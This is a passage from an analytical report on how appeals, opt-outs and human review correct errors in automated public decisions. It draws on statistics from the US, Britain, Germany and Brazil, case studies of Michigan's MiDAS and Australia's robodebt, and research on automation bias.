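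Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. People appealed 6.4% of its refusals in 2022, and 28.7% of these first-level appeals succeeded. The success rate can mislead on its own because it doesn't account for how many refusals people appeal. Appeals about medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs succeeded most often, at 63.9%, but people appealed only 1.5% of those refusals, so appeals overturned about 1% of them, the smallest share for any service. Appeals overturned about 5% of refusals for ambulance transport, where only 26.3% of appeals succeeded but people appealed 19.6% of refusals.

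Insurers had to post their 2025 figures on their own websites by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the largest insurers' figures and reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed. This does not necessarily mean the rate fell from 80.7%, because the new figure covers six insurers, leaves out urgent requests and gives more weight to insurers with more members. The posted figures also do not have to include the number of appeals received, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or had none to consider.

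The rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% for plans on the federal insurance marketplace. The gap may exist because a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look harder the first time someone appeals. Shavell predicted roughly this effect in 2006, but the three markets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether automatic review causes the gap.

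*Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a statistical release from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, tracks claims for the main disability benefit in England and Wales from one stage to the next. From 2021 to 2025 the department made 3.6 million first decisions after an assessment, and 54% of them granted an award. People who disagree must first ask the department to reconsider, and they did so for 20% of the decisions. The department changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed, and about a third of all completed reconsiderations then led to an appeal to an independent tribunal.

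The department conceded 19% of these appeals before the hearing, and tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions that reached one. Overall, people appealed 7% of first decisions, and tribunals overturned 3% of all first decisions. Counting successful reconsiderations and concessions as well, about 7% of first decisions changed at some stage.

The department changes few decisions at reconsideration but loses many appeals, partly because people with weak cases tend to give up after the first rejection. The kind of review also matters. In 2019 the department began to contact claimants during reconsideration, where it thought this appropriate, to collect more evidence. As officials moved from something like a record check towards a fresh decision, the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The share later fell, and was 26% in the quarter to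 April 2026.

Tribunals overturned 67% of the disability decisions they heard in April to June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). For Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, the rate was 45%. Across all social security appeals, the average case that ended in that quarter had taken 37 weeks. Half of the reconsiderations of new disability claims in April had taken more than 43 days, so someone who has to go through both reconsideration and appeal can easily wait ten months. The delays are likely to get worse, because the tribunal received 46,000 social security appeals in the quarter and disposed of only 31,000.

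The numbers are far larger in German taxation. *Fehler in der Steuererklärung gemacht?*, from the taxpayers' association Lohnsteuerhilfe Bayern, reports that taxpayers filed 5.9 million objections in 2024 and that offices changed 2.8 million tax assessments afterwards. *Forum Ausgabe 36*, a client magazine from the tax advisory firm ADS, puts that year's success rate at 68%. The two sources are compatible if the offices settled about 4.1 million objections and left the rest pending. In Hesse alone, OFD Hessen counted 331,755 settled objections in 2025.

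The German federal finance ministry's *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2021* (BMF, 2022) reports 3.05 million new objections to tax office decisions in 2021. Tax offices allowed 63.4% of the objections they settled that year. Taxpayers brought 55,961 lawsuits against tax offices in the same year, fewer than one for every fifty objections, so nearly all of these disputes end with a reviewer inside the tax office. These totals can't be turned into an appeal rate, because the ministry has no figure for how many decisions tax offices issue each year. It also doesn't know what people object to, which can be an audit order or a refusal to defer payment as well as a tax assessment.

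| Decisions | Share people challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded | Share of decisions changed | Who made the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | Private insurers, with an unknown amount of automation |
| Traditional Medicare refusals, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | Medicare, with an unknown amount of automation |
| British disability decisions, 2021–2025, on reconsideration | 20% | 16% | About 3% | Officials, after an assessment |
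| The same decisions, at a tribunal hearing | 7%, including appeals that never reached a hearing | 65% of those heard | 3% | Officials, after an assessment |
| German tax decisions, 2024 | Unknown | 68% | Unknown | Officials and software |

The two American rows include only refusals, while the British rows include every first decision, even full awards that nobody had reason to dispute. The British shares would be higher if they were based on refusals alone.

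### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The people who appealed Medicare Advantage refusals were not a random sample, so the four-in-five reversal rate among them does not give the error rate for all refusals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, nobody would know how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. The share of all refusals that were wrong could then be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to 97.8%, if every one was wrong. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but it cannot be worked out from the appeal figures alone.

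To estimate the error rate, an agency would have to draw a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody contested, and have caseworkers decide them again. This would also show which kinds of error never lead to an appeal.

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. KFF notes that a request may simply have lacked a document that arrived with the appeal, and the German finance ministry warns against automatically concluding from a successful objection that the original decision contained an error. If Ruth forgot to attach proof of her rent and sent it in later, the agency would record a reversal even though the refusal was correct on the evidence it had. Reviewers also sometimes uphold bad decisions, which then appear in the statistics as correct.

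None of these figures covers automated decisions alone. KFF says insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests and thinks technology probably helps explain why the typical request gets an answer in about a day, but the reports do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff. In Britain, a health professional assesses the claimant and a case manager at the department handles the claim. In Germany, if Baden-Württemberg is any guide, officials are involved in most income tax cases. The high reversal rates are therefore evidence of how people and insurers behave once somebody complains, not of whether machines make more or fewer mistakes than officials.

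The closest thing to an exception is a small part of the British scheme, in which the department automatically disallows a claim if the claimant does not return a form by the deadline. (These cases are not among the 3.6 million decisions, which all followed an assessment.) In 2021 the department changed the time allowed for returning the form, and many claims failed this way. The share of reconsiderations that succeeded then jumped in July. The department can easily apply a deadline without looking at the person, and can easily reverse the decision once the person explains why the form was late. An appeal therefore suits such errors well, provided that the claimant responds to the next letter after missing the first.

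### What people consider fair in a review

People can find a route unfair even if it corrects many errors, and fewer will appeal if they expect an unfair hearing. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues, who had earlier analysed the Australian submissions, tested what people want from a review. They used a choice-based conjoint analysis, in which participants chose between invented ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options differed in who carried out the review, how it worked and how long it took, so the researchers could work out from the choices how much each feature mattered.

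People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In a survey that accompanied the experiment, they also rated human review with participation as the fairest. Some explained that they valued dignity and human involvement, and some thought a person would understand their situation fully and accurately, but they also associated the fairest process with the best chance of a favourable outcome.

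That last reason makes the finding harder to use. People who think a human will be kinder are expressing a hope about the decision as much as a view about procedure, and a strict caseworker would disappoint them. The preference for taking part is easier to build on because taking part also has a practical benefit. Ruth's payslip gets into the file only if someone gives her a chance to send it. A human who only checked the record would satisfy the wish for a human reviewer without giving her that chance.

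The study compared ways of reviewing a decision after it was made, so it cannot show whether people would have preferred to opt out beforehand. Participants also chose between descriptions of reviews, and someone whose rent is overdue might well choose a one-hour re-run over a sympathetic hearing that took 37 weeks.

### When one fault produces thousands of errors

Both routes treat each wrongful refusal as a separate event, which some European scholars of administrative law consider their basic weakness. When officials decided every case by hand, they worked slowly, so a misguided instruction could do only limited damage before a successful challenge stopped it. With software, one choice about data or rules decides thousands of cases almost at once. Yet the law gives each person the same individual right whether the fault affected one claimant or a hundred thousand, and leaves each of them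 to discover the problem and complain.

Appeals are likely to leave many automated errors uncorrected. If a faulty update wrongly refused 100,000 British claimants and they all appealed to the social security tribunal, hearing their cases would take more than nine months at the current pace, even if the tribunal heard no others. If, more realistically, a tenth of them appealed, the tribunal might cope, but 90,000 errors would stand. Hardly anyone will appeal over $15, even when the agency has kept $15 from everybody. A wrong fraud flag in one agency's records can also prompt checks or refusals at others, so someone who wins the first appeal may have to start again elsewhere.

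An opt-out does no better than an appeal. It would protect only the few people who happened to use it, and they would have no way of knowing what error they had avoided.

The proposed remedy would require an independent body to examine and license a system before an agency starts using it, since the agency and its supplier both have reasons to overlook problems. Any agency that later learned of a possible fault would have to suspend the system, find everyone affected and put things right without waiting for them to claim. In the earlier example, one successful appeal would lead to the correction of all 10,000 refusals instead of only 640. The collapse of automated schemes in Michigan and Australia is a serious argument for such a duty.

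Bulk correction works best for faults that are the same for everyone. An agency that has used last year's income limit can find every claim between the old limit and the new one, apply the right figure and pay people without involving a caseworker. Double payroll entries are harder, because software could list suspicious cases but somebody would have to check them. One-off payments that the rules exclude may leave no trace in the records, so the agency still depends on claimants to tell it what the money was.

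An agency also must learn of a fault before it can correct the affected decisions automatically, and an appeal is one of the most likely ways for it to find out. The 640 successful appeals in the example may therefore lead to corrections in many more cases. But an agency cannot sensibly suspend a benefits system every time someone alleges a fault, since that would stop payments to people with valid claims. It may do better to suspend only automated refusals while it finds out whether the complaint concerns one claim or the whole system.

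## What happened when appeal was the main safeguard

Michigan, Australia and Brazil each automated large numbers of benefit decisions and offered no general opt-out. Anyone who thought a decision was wrong had to challenge it afterwards. The Michigan and Australian schemes collapsed, while Brazil's is still growing. All three places had outside reviewers with the power to correct a case, but most people who received bad decisions seem never to have reached them.

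### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to the local broadcaster FOX 17 (2016), the system decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the system's design allowed it to run without human oversight.

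One of its methods was to spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the other eight, truthfully reporting no earnings for them. The system assigned him $500 for every week, so he appeared to have hidden $4,000. An investigator could have settled the matter by asking the employer for the man's last day of work.

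MiDAS sent a questionnaire instead, usually with ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If nobody replied, the system could find fraud on that basis alone. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds. According to press accounts, the agency had shed about a third of its staff, about 400 people, around the time of the launch, so fewer officials were available to explain the questionnaires and penalties.

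People had 30 days to contest a finding. If the agency stood by it, they could go to an administrative law judge, who heard evidence, considered the case almost afresh, and could cancel the finding. A state audit found that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases, according to another report from FOX 17 (2016).

Getting to a judge was harder. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. One representative complained to the broadcaster that claimants took time off work and gathered documents for an in-person hearing, then had their case dismissed when they arrived. The backlog included cases other than fraud, so it does not show what share of people accused of fraud appealed. Someone who first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund had probably missed the deadline to appeal.

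Pressure from journalists, claimants' lawyers and a federal lawsuit did more than the appeals to reveal the scale of the problem. In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start to double-check the system's findings, and it then re-examined old cases. The first large batch of results, released in December 2016, covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. Of these, 20,965 were wrong, which Associated Press (2017) reports as a 93% error rate.

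The agency also went back over cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) says that officials were working through about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those they had reviewed that year. The figures usually given for the whole exercise are:

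| Who made the fraud finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The gap is large, but it doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. Officials may have been more likely to handle a case if the claimant had answered the questionnaire, and those answers would have given them more facts to work with. A reversal also removed the accusation of fraud, but it didn't always mean that the person had been entitled to all the money. And 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud findings, so merely putting an official somewhere in the process would still have left thousands of innocent people accused.

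Claimants then had to litigate whether they could sue. The state argued that they had waited too long, but in April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from when the state took their money, not from when it sent the notice. The same year, a federal appeals court let a separate case against agency officials go ahead because the right to notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property was well established. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. That autumn the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, by which time someone who lost a tax refund in 2014 had waited eight years.

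### Australia's averaged debts

Australia made a similar arithmetical mistake with annual income. In 2015, the Department of Human Services began piloting the scheme now known as robodebt. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, its purpose was to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by the number of fortnights they had worked or, in many cases, by the number of fortnights in the whole year. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Students and casual workers were especially likely to appear to owe money because their earnings vary most.

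The system also had Ruth's problem, sometimes treating an employer's trading name and registered company name as two employers and counting the same wages twice.

Compliance officers used to handle these discrepancies by hand. They selected the most likely overpayments, around 20,000 a year, and could get payroll details from employers. Under robodebt the department left most of that work to recipients, who had to find payslips that might be five years old or accept the average. It also brought in labour-hire staff with less training to help with the volume. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department warning that the process was creating false debts. The averaging continued, and the staff who understood the problem had no authority to stop it.

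The automation left little room for judgement. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described a set of business rules that could take only predefined actions on the data they received. The Commission called for a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision.

On paper, recipients could ask the department to reassess a debt and then have one of its review officers look at it. If that failed, they could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In 2017 the tribunal found that debts of this kind could not be legally enforced. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who had run the department's internal reviews, admitted in evidence that she had never read that ruling.

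The tribunal itself gave people a proper review. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, set aside several debts in 2017 because an average did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and the department had to prove the debt. Other members reached similar decisions. Each ruling helped the person who brought the case, but the department kept averaging other people's income.

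The Canberra Times explains how that was possible. First-tier tribunal decisions were not public. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, along with any ruling on averaging, but the department did not appeal. According to the Royal Commission, it "felt free to reject the reasoning" and kept using the method. Its few private losses had little effect on the scheme, which a public defeat could have ended.

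Only a small fraction of the people with debts reached the tribunal. Some never had the chance to object. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government cancelled almost 200,000 open investigations in October 2022, and that about 73,000 of the people concerned had never known they were under review.

Test cases in the Federal Court ended the scheme. Deanna Amato brought one of them with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was not valid. By then it had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement worth $1.2 billion.

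The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which aim to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions. In its response, the Australian Government acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped robodebt long before the Federal Court did. Reform is unfinished, and in March 2026 Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, called for a law to govern how the public service automates decisions.

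### Brazil's automatic refusals

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) decides claims for pensions, maternity pay and disability benefits. It began automating these decisions in September 2017, starting with old-age pensions for urban workers. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from auditors' reports, in particular *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), by the federal comptroller's office (CGU), and *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), by INSS's own audit department.

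A program called Workflow compares each claim with stored scenarios. A scenario combines the claimant's answers on the form, data from government records and the presence of certain attachments. If a claim matches a scenario, the program refuses it, asks for documents or sends it to the benefits system for a decision. The program registers that a marriage certificate is attached but does not read the certificate. The internal auditors counted 536 active scenarios for six benefits in October 2025 and could not find a document describing their contents.

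Automatic refusals grew much faster than automatic awards from 2021 to 2022. Refusals rose from 204,275 to 869,558, while awards rose from 285,989 to 455,829. The refusal rate rose from 41% to 65% for automatic decisions and fell from 53% to 50% for officials' decisions. CGU suggests that officials may have refused some of the automatically refused claims anyway. In the first half of 2025, the software decided 543,419 claims for the six benefits and refused slightly more than half (280,231).

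INSS kept its caseworkers, but staff at local offices stopped screening claims when applications moved online. Before that, they had screened them when people came in to apply. CGU thinks the change may explain part of the rise in refusals. Few people were watching the software. In October 2022 only two permanent officials worked directly on the automation, or twelve including those involved indirectly. INSS (2026) said in March 2026 that all its staff could analyse claims, and that it was expanding a national queue in which they earn bonuses for extra cases.

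A claimant whom INSS refuses can go to the Social Security Appeals Council (CRPS), which is separate from the institute and can overrule it. CGU's figures make it possible to compare how often people appealed against officials and against software:

| Year and source of the refusal | Refusals | Appeals | Share appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, officials | 1,929,521 | 135,113 | 7.0% |
| 2021, software | 204,275 | 10,915 | 5.3% |
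| 2022, officials | 2,076,402 | 149,545 | 7.2% |
| 2022, software | 869,558 | 50,464 | 5.8% |

The auditors extracted these data in February 2023, so they may have missed some appeals against refusals from late 2022. The lower rate for software might mean that it handled more hopeless claims. But the refusal letters can't have helped people appeal. INSS's auditors examined 261 automatic refusals from early 2025 and found that 241 of the files lacked some required records. Some letters told people that their documents did not prove they had lived with a partner who had died, although the program had not read the documents. In a group of claims for children affected by the Zika virus, the files contained no reason for the refusal.

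In the same sample, 78 claimants (30%) had applied again, one of them ten times within six months. A new application can be quicker than an appeal, but the claimant may lose the money for the months in between, and the same software may decide it. One woman applied for maternity pay in December 2024, was automatically refused in January, applied again in May and was automatically refused again. Fifteen people in the sample eventually got their benefit through a new application, and in each case an official made the decision.

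Winning an appeal does not always bring prompt payment. *Benefícios do INSS podem sair mais rápido após recurso* (Macario, 2026) reported a change in June that could shorten the wait after a successful appeal. *Previdência quer concessão automática de benefício após recurso favorável do INSS* (Tomazelli, 2026) reported that by August the pensions ministry wanted INSS to put favourable CRPS rulings into effect automatically. This would be a good use of automation, since the council has already decided the case and only payment remains.

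The auditors found the errors mostly by reading files. In one case, a representative applied for a survivor's pension on behalf of an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The form asked "What is your relationship to the deceased person?", and the representative gave their own relationship instead of the child's. The program classified the claimant as an adult child without a disability and refused the claim. In other files, someone had ticked a box saying that a child of twelve, nine or one was legally emancipated. Contradictory information of this kind led to 110 of the 261 refusals. INSS could have sent these claims to an official or asked for more documents.

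The federal audit court, the TCU, found faults in 13.20% of officials' refusals from 2023 and 10.94% of automatic refusals from January to May 2024, Correio da Manhã (2025) reports. Anota Manaus adds that another 28.64% of the automatic refusals had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong result. The periods and probably the mix of claims differed, so the small gap in the software's favour is weak evidence that it did better. But the figures do rule out the simple explanation that automation replaced reliable decisions with unreliable ones.

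People who get an award can be underpaid too, because the software counts only the work periods that the records confirm and leaves out any with a query. In 29 of 60 automatic awards that the internal auditors checked, the pension was lower than the estimate the claimant had seen when applying. In one case, the estimate was R$5,776 a month and the pension was R$2,539. In June 2026 the TCU ordered INSS to pay the undisputed amount and tell people what they could correct to get more, according to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026). INSS had up to 180 days to comply, which would run to early December 2026 if counted from the ruling.

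Refusals of all kinds have continued to rise. From January to May 2026, INSS refused an average of 668,600 claims a month, two-thirds more than in 2021, while awards grew slightly faster, according to O Popular (2026). The queue halved between February and July, to 1.55 million. Faster decisions help people who are waiting for money, but a wrong refusal also removes someone from the queue, at least until that person applies again.

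### Whether an opt-out would have helped

People can opt out only if they know a decision is coming, and in Michigan and Australia they often did not. The agencies opened these cases themselves, sometimes years after the benefit had ended, so there was no application form that could offer the choice. A standing notice like the one in Cayman law could have covered future decisions, but to use it, somebody claiming unemployment benefit in 2013 would have had to foresee a fraud accusation in 2015. Governments are also reluctant to let people opt out of fraud checks. Even the American memo that required an opt-out in 2024 made an exception for AI used solely against fraud.

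The agencies could have used their first letter to offer a choice between the automated result and an official's investigation. In Australia this might have prevented many debts, if the official could go back to the old method of checking with the employer. An official who had to use the average would have produced the same debt more slowly. In Michigan, opting out would have halved a person's risk of a false accusation if staff had kept their 44% error rate on the cases the computer decided alone. In both places, people who never got the letter would have missed the offer.

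A better safeguard for such cases is to require an official to confirm the facts, without anyone having to ask, before the agency accuses a person of fraud or demands repayment. Michigan moved in that direction when it promised to have employees double-check the results.

In Brazil, by contrast, people do apply, so an opt-out could go on the form. The form has contained something close to one. Some workers can count "special time", meaning time spent in harmful conditions, towards a pension. CGU reported in 2023 that claimants who ticked the box for special time would always get a manual review. This resembled the German free-text field, but few claimants can have known that ticking the box led to a manual review, and many did not understand the term "special time". In the 2025 sample, some people attached official records of hazardous work but answered that they had no special time. At least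 one answered yes, listed no dates and was refused automatically, so by then ticking the box no longer guaranteed a manual review.

The TCU's error rates give an average claimant little reason to opt out, and choosing an official could mean a longer wait. An official would probably have changed the outcome for the 11-year-old, because the child's age was in the file. But the representative did not know that the answer would cause the claim to fail, just as Ruth did not know about her duplicate payroll entry. A rule that sends contradictory claims to an official would have caught this one without anyone having to ask.

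INSS's procedures require an official to review a rural worker's claim when government records neither confirm nor disprove the periods of farm work. The internal auditors found nine claims that the program had refused without sending them to an official or asking for documents. Two of the claimants would have qualified if they had been able to prove the missing years.

### Weak reviews, bad rules and bad data

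Shallow reviews explain only part of this, and they happened inside the agencies. The outside reviewers did rather well. Michigan's judges often ruled against the agency, and Carney and his colleagues found the central flaw in robodebt within two years of its launch. Within the agencies, Australian review officers worked in a department that had dismissed the tribunal's reasoning, and the same program could assess Brazilians again when they reapplied. In these places, a fresh decision by an official with the power to investigate would have helped many individuals.

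Bad data played a smaller part than one might expect. The tax and wage totals in Australia and Michigan were often correct, but the agencies wrongly assumed that people had earned the money evenly. A reviewer who only checked the records would have found matching figures and upheld the debt, while one who asked for payslips would have cancelled it. The real data problems included duplicate employers in Australia and, in a way, the answers on the Brazilian forms, although INSS caused many of those by asking confusing questions.

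When a rule itself is unlawful or badly chosen, however, even an excellent review fixes the problem for only one person at a time. In 2022 INSS automatically refused 120,220 disability claims because the claimant appeared to have a job. Some of these people had merely mentioned paid work, however informal, when they registered for social programmes. At the end of December a new regulation established that such a statement could not by itself justify a refusal. In January 2023 there were 28 automatic refusals on this ground. Individual appeals to the CRPS would have taken a very long time to achieve the same result.

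Appeals could have prompted such changes earlier if anyone had been obliged to act on them. Brazil's maternity pay form is an example. From August 2022 the program refused every woman who answered no when asked whether she had stopped work, a question that many may have taken to mean stopping for good. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and appeals against them rose from 259 to 5,181. CGU pointed out the problem in October 2023, but in the first half of 2025 the program was still refusing claims because of that one answer, without checking it against employment records. The internal auditors found two such refusals in their sample, and both women had stopped work. One was paid after she applied again and an official looked at her claim. The other was not insured, so she was not entitled to the money, but the program had given her the wrong reason.

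## Whether the human makes an independent judgement

Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff had some part in making them. An official protects people only if he or she would sometimes, for good reason, reach a different result from the system. An opt-out or appeal can meet every formal requirement without providing such an official.

Suppose Ruth opts out. Her caseworker opens the claim on a screen that already shows "income $2,200, not eligible". The payroll entries do add up to $2,200, and the caseworker, who has 40 more claims to finish that day, refuses the claim. A trained official with full authority has decided the case, but Ruth has still received the machine's decision, several weeks later than if she had not opted out.

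If Ruth appeals instead, the reviewer starts from a refusal and may ask only whether anything looks wrong with it, not whether she earns less than $1,800 a month.

### Deferring to a machine or to an earlier answer

*Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations that use decision-support software, treats automation bias as a mental shortcut, a description that fits Ruth's caseworker well. The resulting mistake can be an action, such as refusing her because the screen shows a refusal, or an omission, such as not looking for a duplicate because the system raised no alert.

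Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer, whether it came from a person or a machine. A reviewer who upholds a colleague's refusal because it is already on file is anchoring, and this happened long before agencies had computers. Training staff to distrust software may reduce automation bias, but it won't help a reviewer who would defer just as readily to a colleague.

An opt-out gives the human a better chance of judging independently than an appeal does. If the agency takes a claim out of the automated queue before the software runs, the caseworker has no output to follow. A reviewer on appeal always has an earlier decision to follow, and one who works inside the agency may also be reluctant to overturn it. The opt-out loses this advantage if the agency runs the software on opted-out claims anyway and shows caseworkers the result.

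Researchers can separate deference to machines from deference in general by giving people the same advice from different sources. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. This doesn't show that participants judged independently, because people who accepted bad advice equally from both sources would produce the same result.

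In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference. A human check that worked this way would catch errors for some claimants but not for others.

### What officials do with the output

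Dutch police officers were similarly selective in *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding explanations did not affect their trust. An official who suspects most claimants of hiding income would therefore probably accept Ruth's refusal, while one who had seen double payroll entries before might question it.

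*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Members of the public followed incorrect advice from a decision aid in 9.0% of trials, and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, a mistake researchers call algorithm aversion. The percentages seem to count all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. If so, they understate how often people accepted bad advice when they received it, and how common each mistake was depends partly on how often the advice was correct. Cadets are not caseworkers, but the experiment suggests that officials can be too suspicious of software, and a caseworker who overrides correct awards harms claimants.

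Results from hiring are less reassuring. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias even when that bias was moderate. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, apparently about the same experiment, adds that when the bias was severe, even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their decisions by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions.

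The best evidence from real casework is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in an American child protection agency, where teams of about five social workers have minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions but did not follow it mechanically, and they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores were available to the teams, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

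Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because letting the algorithm decide by itself was neither legal nor practical. The gains were largest in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

These workers added something that many of the people screening job applicants did not, probably in part because they knew things the software didn't. The score used past child welfare records, while the team also had the caller's current allegation and could discuss it. The job applicants' résumés seem to have been about equally strong, so participants had little reason to depart from the recommendation. For Ruth, this suggests that a caseworker's independence depends on evidence as much as on attitude, because without a payslip even a sceptical official has little basis for disagreeing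 with the payroll record.

Projections of what human review will achieve sometimes ignore the risk that reviewers will defer to the software. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags possible errors in SNAP, the main American food benefit, before officials authorise payment. The simulation assumes that a reviewer corrects each real error with 80% probability. That figure may be right, but it was not measured. The design is promising because the software gives the reviewer a specific problem to check, so even a reviewer who defers to it will investigate instead of signing a finished refusal. The danger is that reviewers may assume claims without a flag are correct.

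Even excellent reviewers can correct only the cases they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI in public services, makes this point about systems that route some outputs to staff, though its experiment covered a single task and did not observe reviewers' decisions. If Ruth's agency sent caseworkers only the results its software flagged as uncertain, they would never see hers, because the software would not flag a sum. An advantage of opt-outs and appeals is that the claimant, rather than the software, chooses which cases a person sees.

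### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks governments rely far too much on human oversight of algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined policies that prescribe such oversight (40 of them in the 2021 draft) and found two flaws. First, people appear unable to do the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when things go wrong.

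Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the system. He does not conclude that governments should let automated systems decide without human oversight.

Working conditions give his first point some force. Overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, Green said in comments that Hindi (2025) reported for Green's university in *Green*. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) looks at Avola, a tool that recommends whether people qualify for benefits. The public register of algorithms stresses that a caseworker has the final say, but a participant from a civil society organisation said that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time. They could follow Avola's recommendation without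 explaining anything, but if they depart from it they may have to write a report for quality assurance staff, who check whether the departure was justified.

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that this deference comes from incentives and routine as well as cognitive bias. After seeing hundreds of helpful outputs, an official sees little apparent benefit in spending time checking the next one carefully. On this view, an agency could hire more sceptical people and find them just as deferential within a year or two.

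Grimon and Mills provide the most direct evidence against the claim that people cannot make an independent judgement. Michigan's administrative law judges, who often ruled against the agency, are another counterexample. *‘Just like I thought’* also suggests that officials could correct faulty recommendations, but may ignore good ones that conflict with their prejudices.

These findings are a better answer to Green's first point than to his second. A successful trial in one child protection agency doesn't show that a hurried caseworker elsewhere will catch errors, yet an agency could cite the trial to defend a much worse arrangement. Green seems right to demand evidence about the particular form of oversight, and Grimon and Mills show that an agency can produce it. His second point also applies to the opt-out, because an agency can defend a poor system by saying that nobody has to use it.

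### When a score counts as the decision

European law offers one way to look past a nominal human decision. In the SCHUFA case, OQ, a woman who had been refused a loan, asked the credit agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the score was itself an automated decision.

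In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The court concluded that the score significantly affected people, relying on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Because lenders "draw strongly" on the score, producing it counts as the decision.

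The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything to OQ because it had decided nothing, and the bank would have to give her an explanation that it could not give. The Court of Justice returned to people's right to information about automated decisions in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes that case, in which an Austrian failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month.

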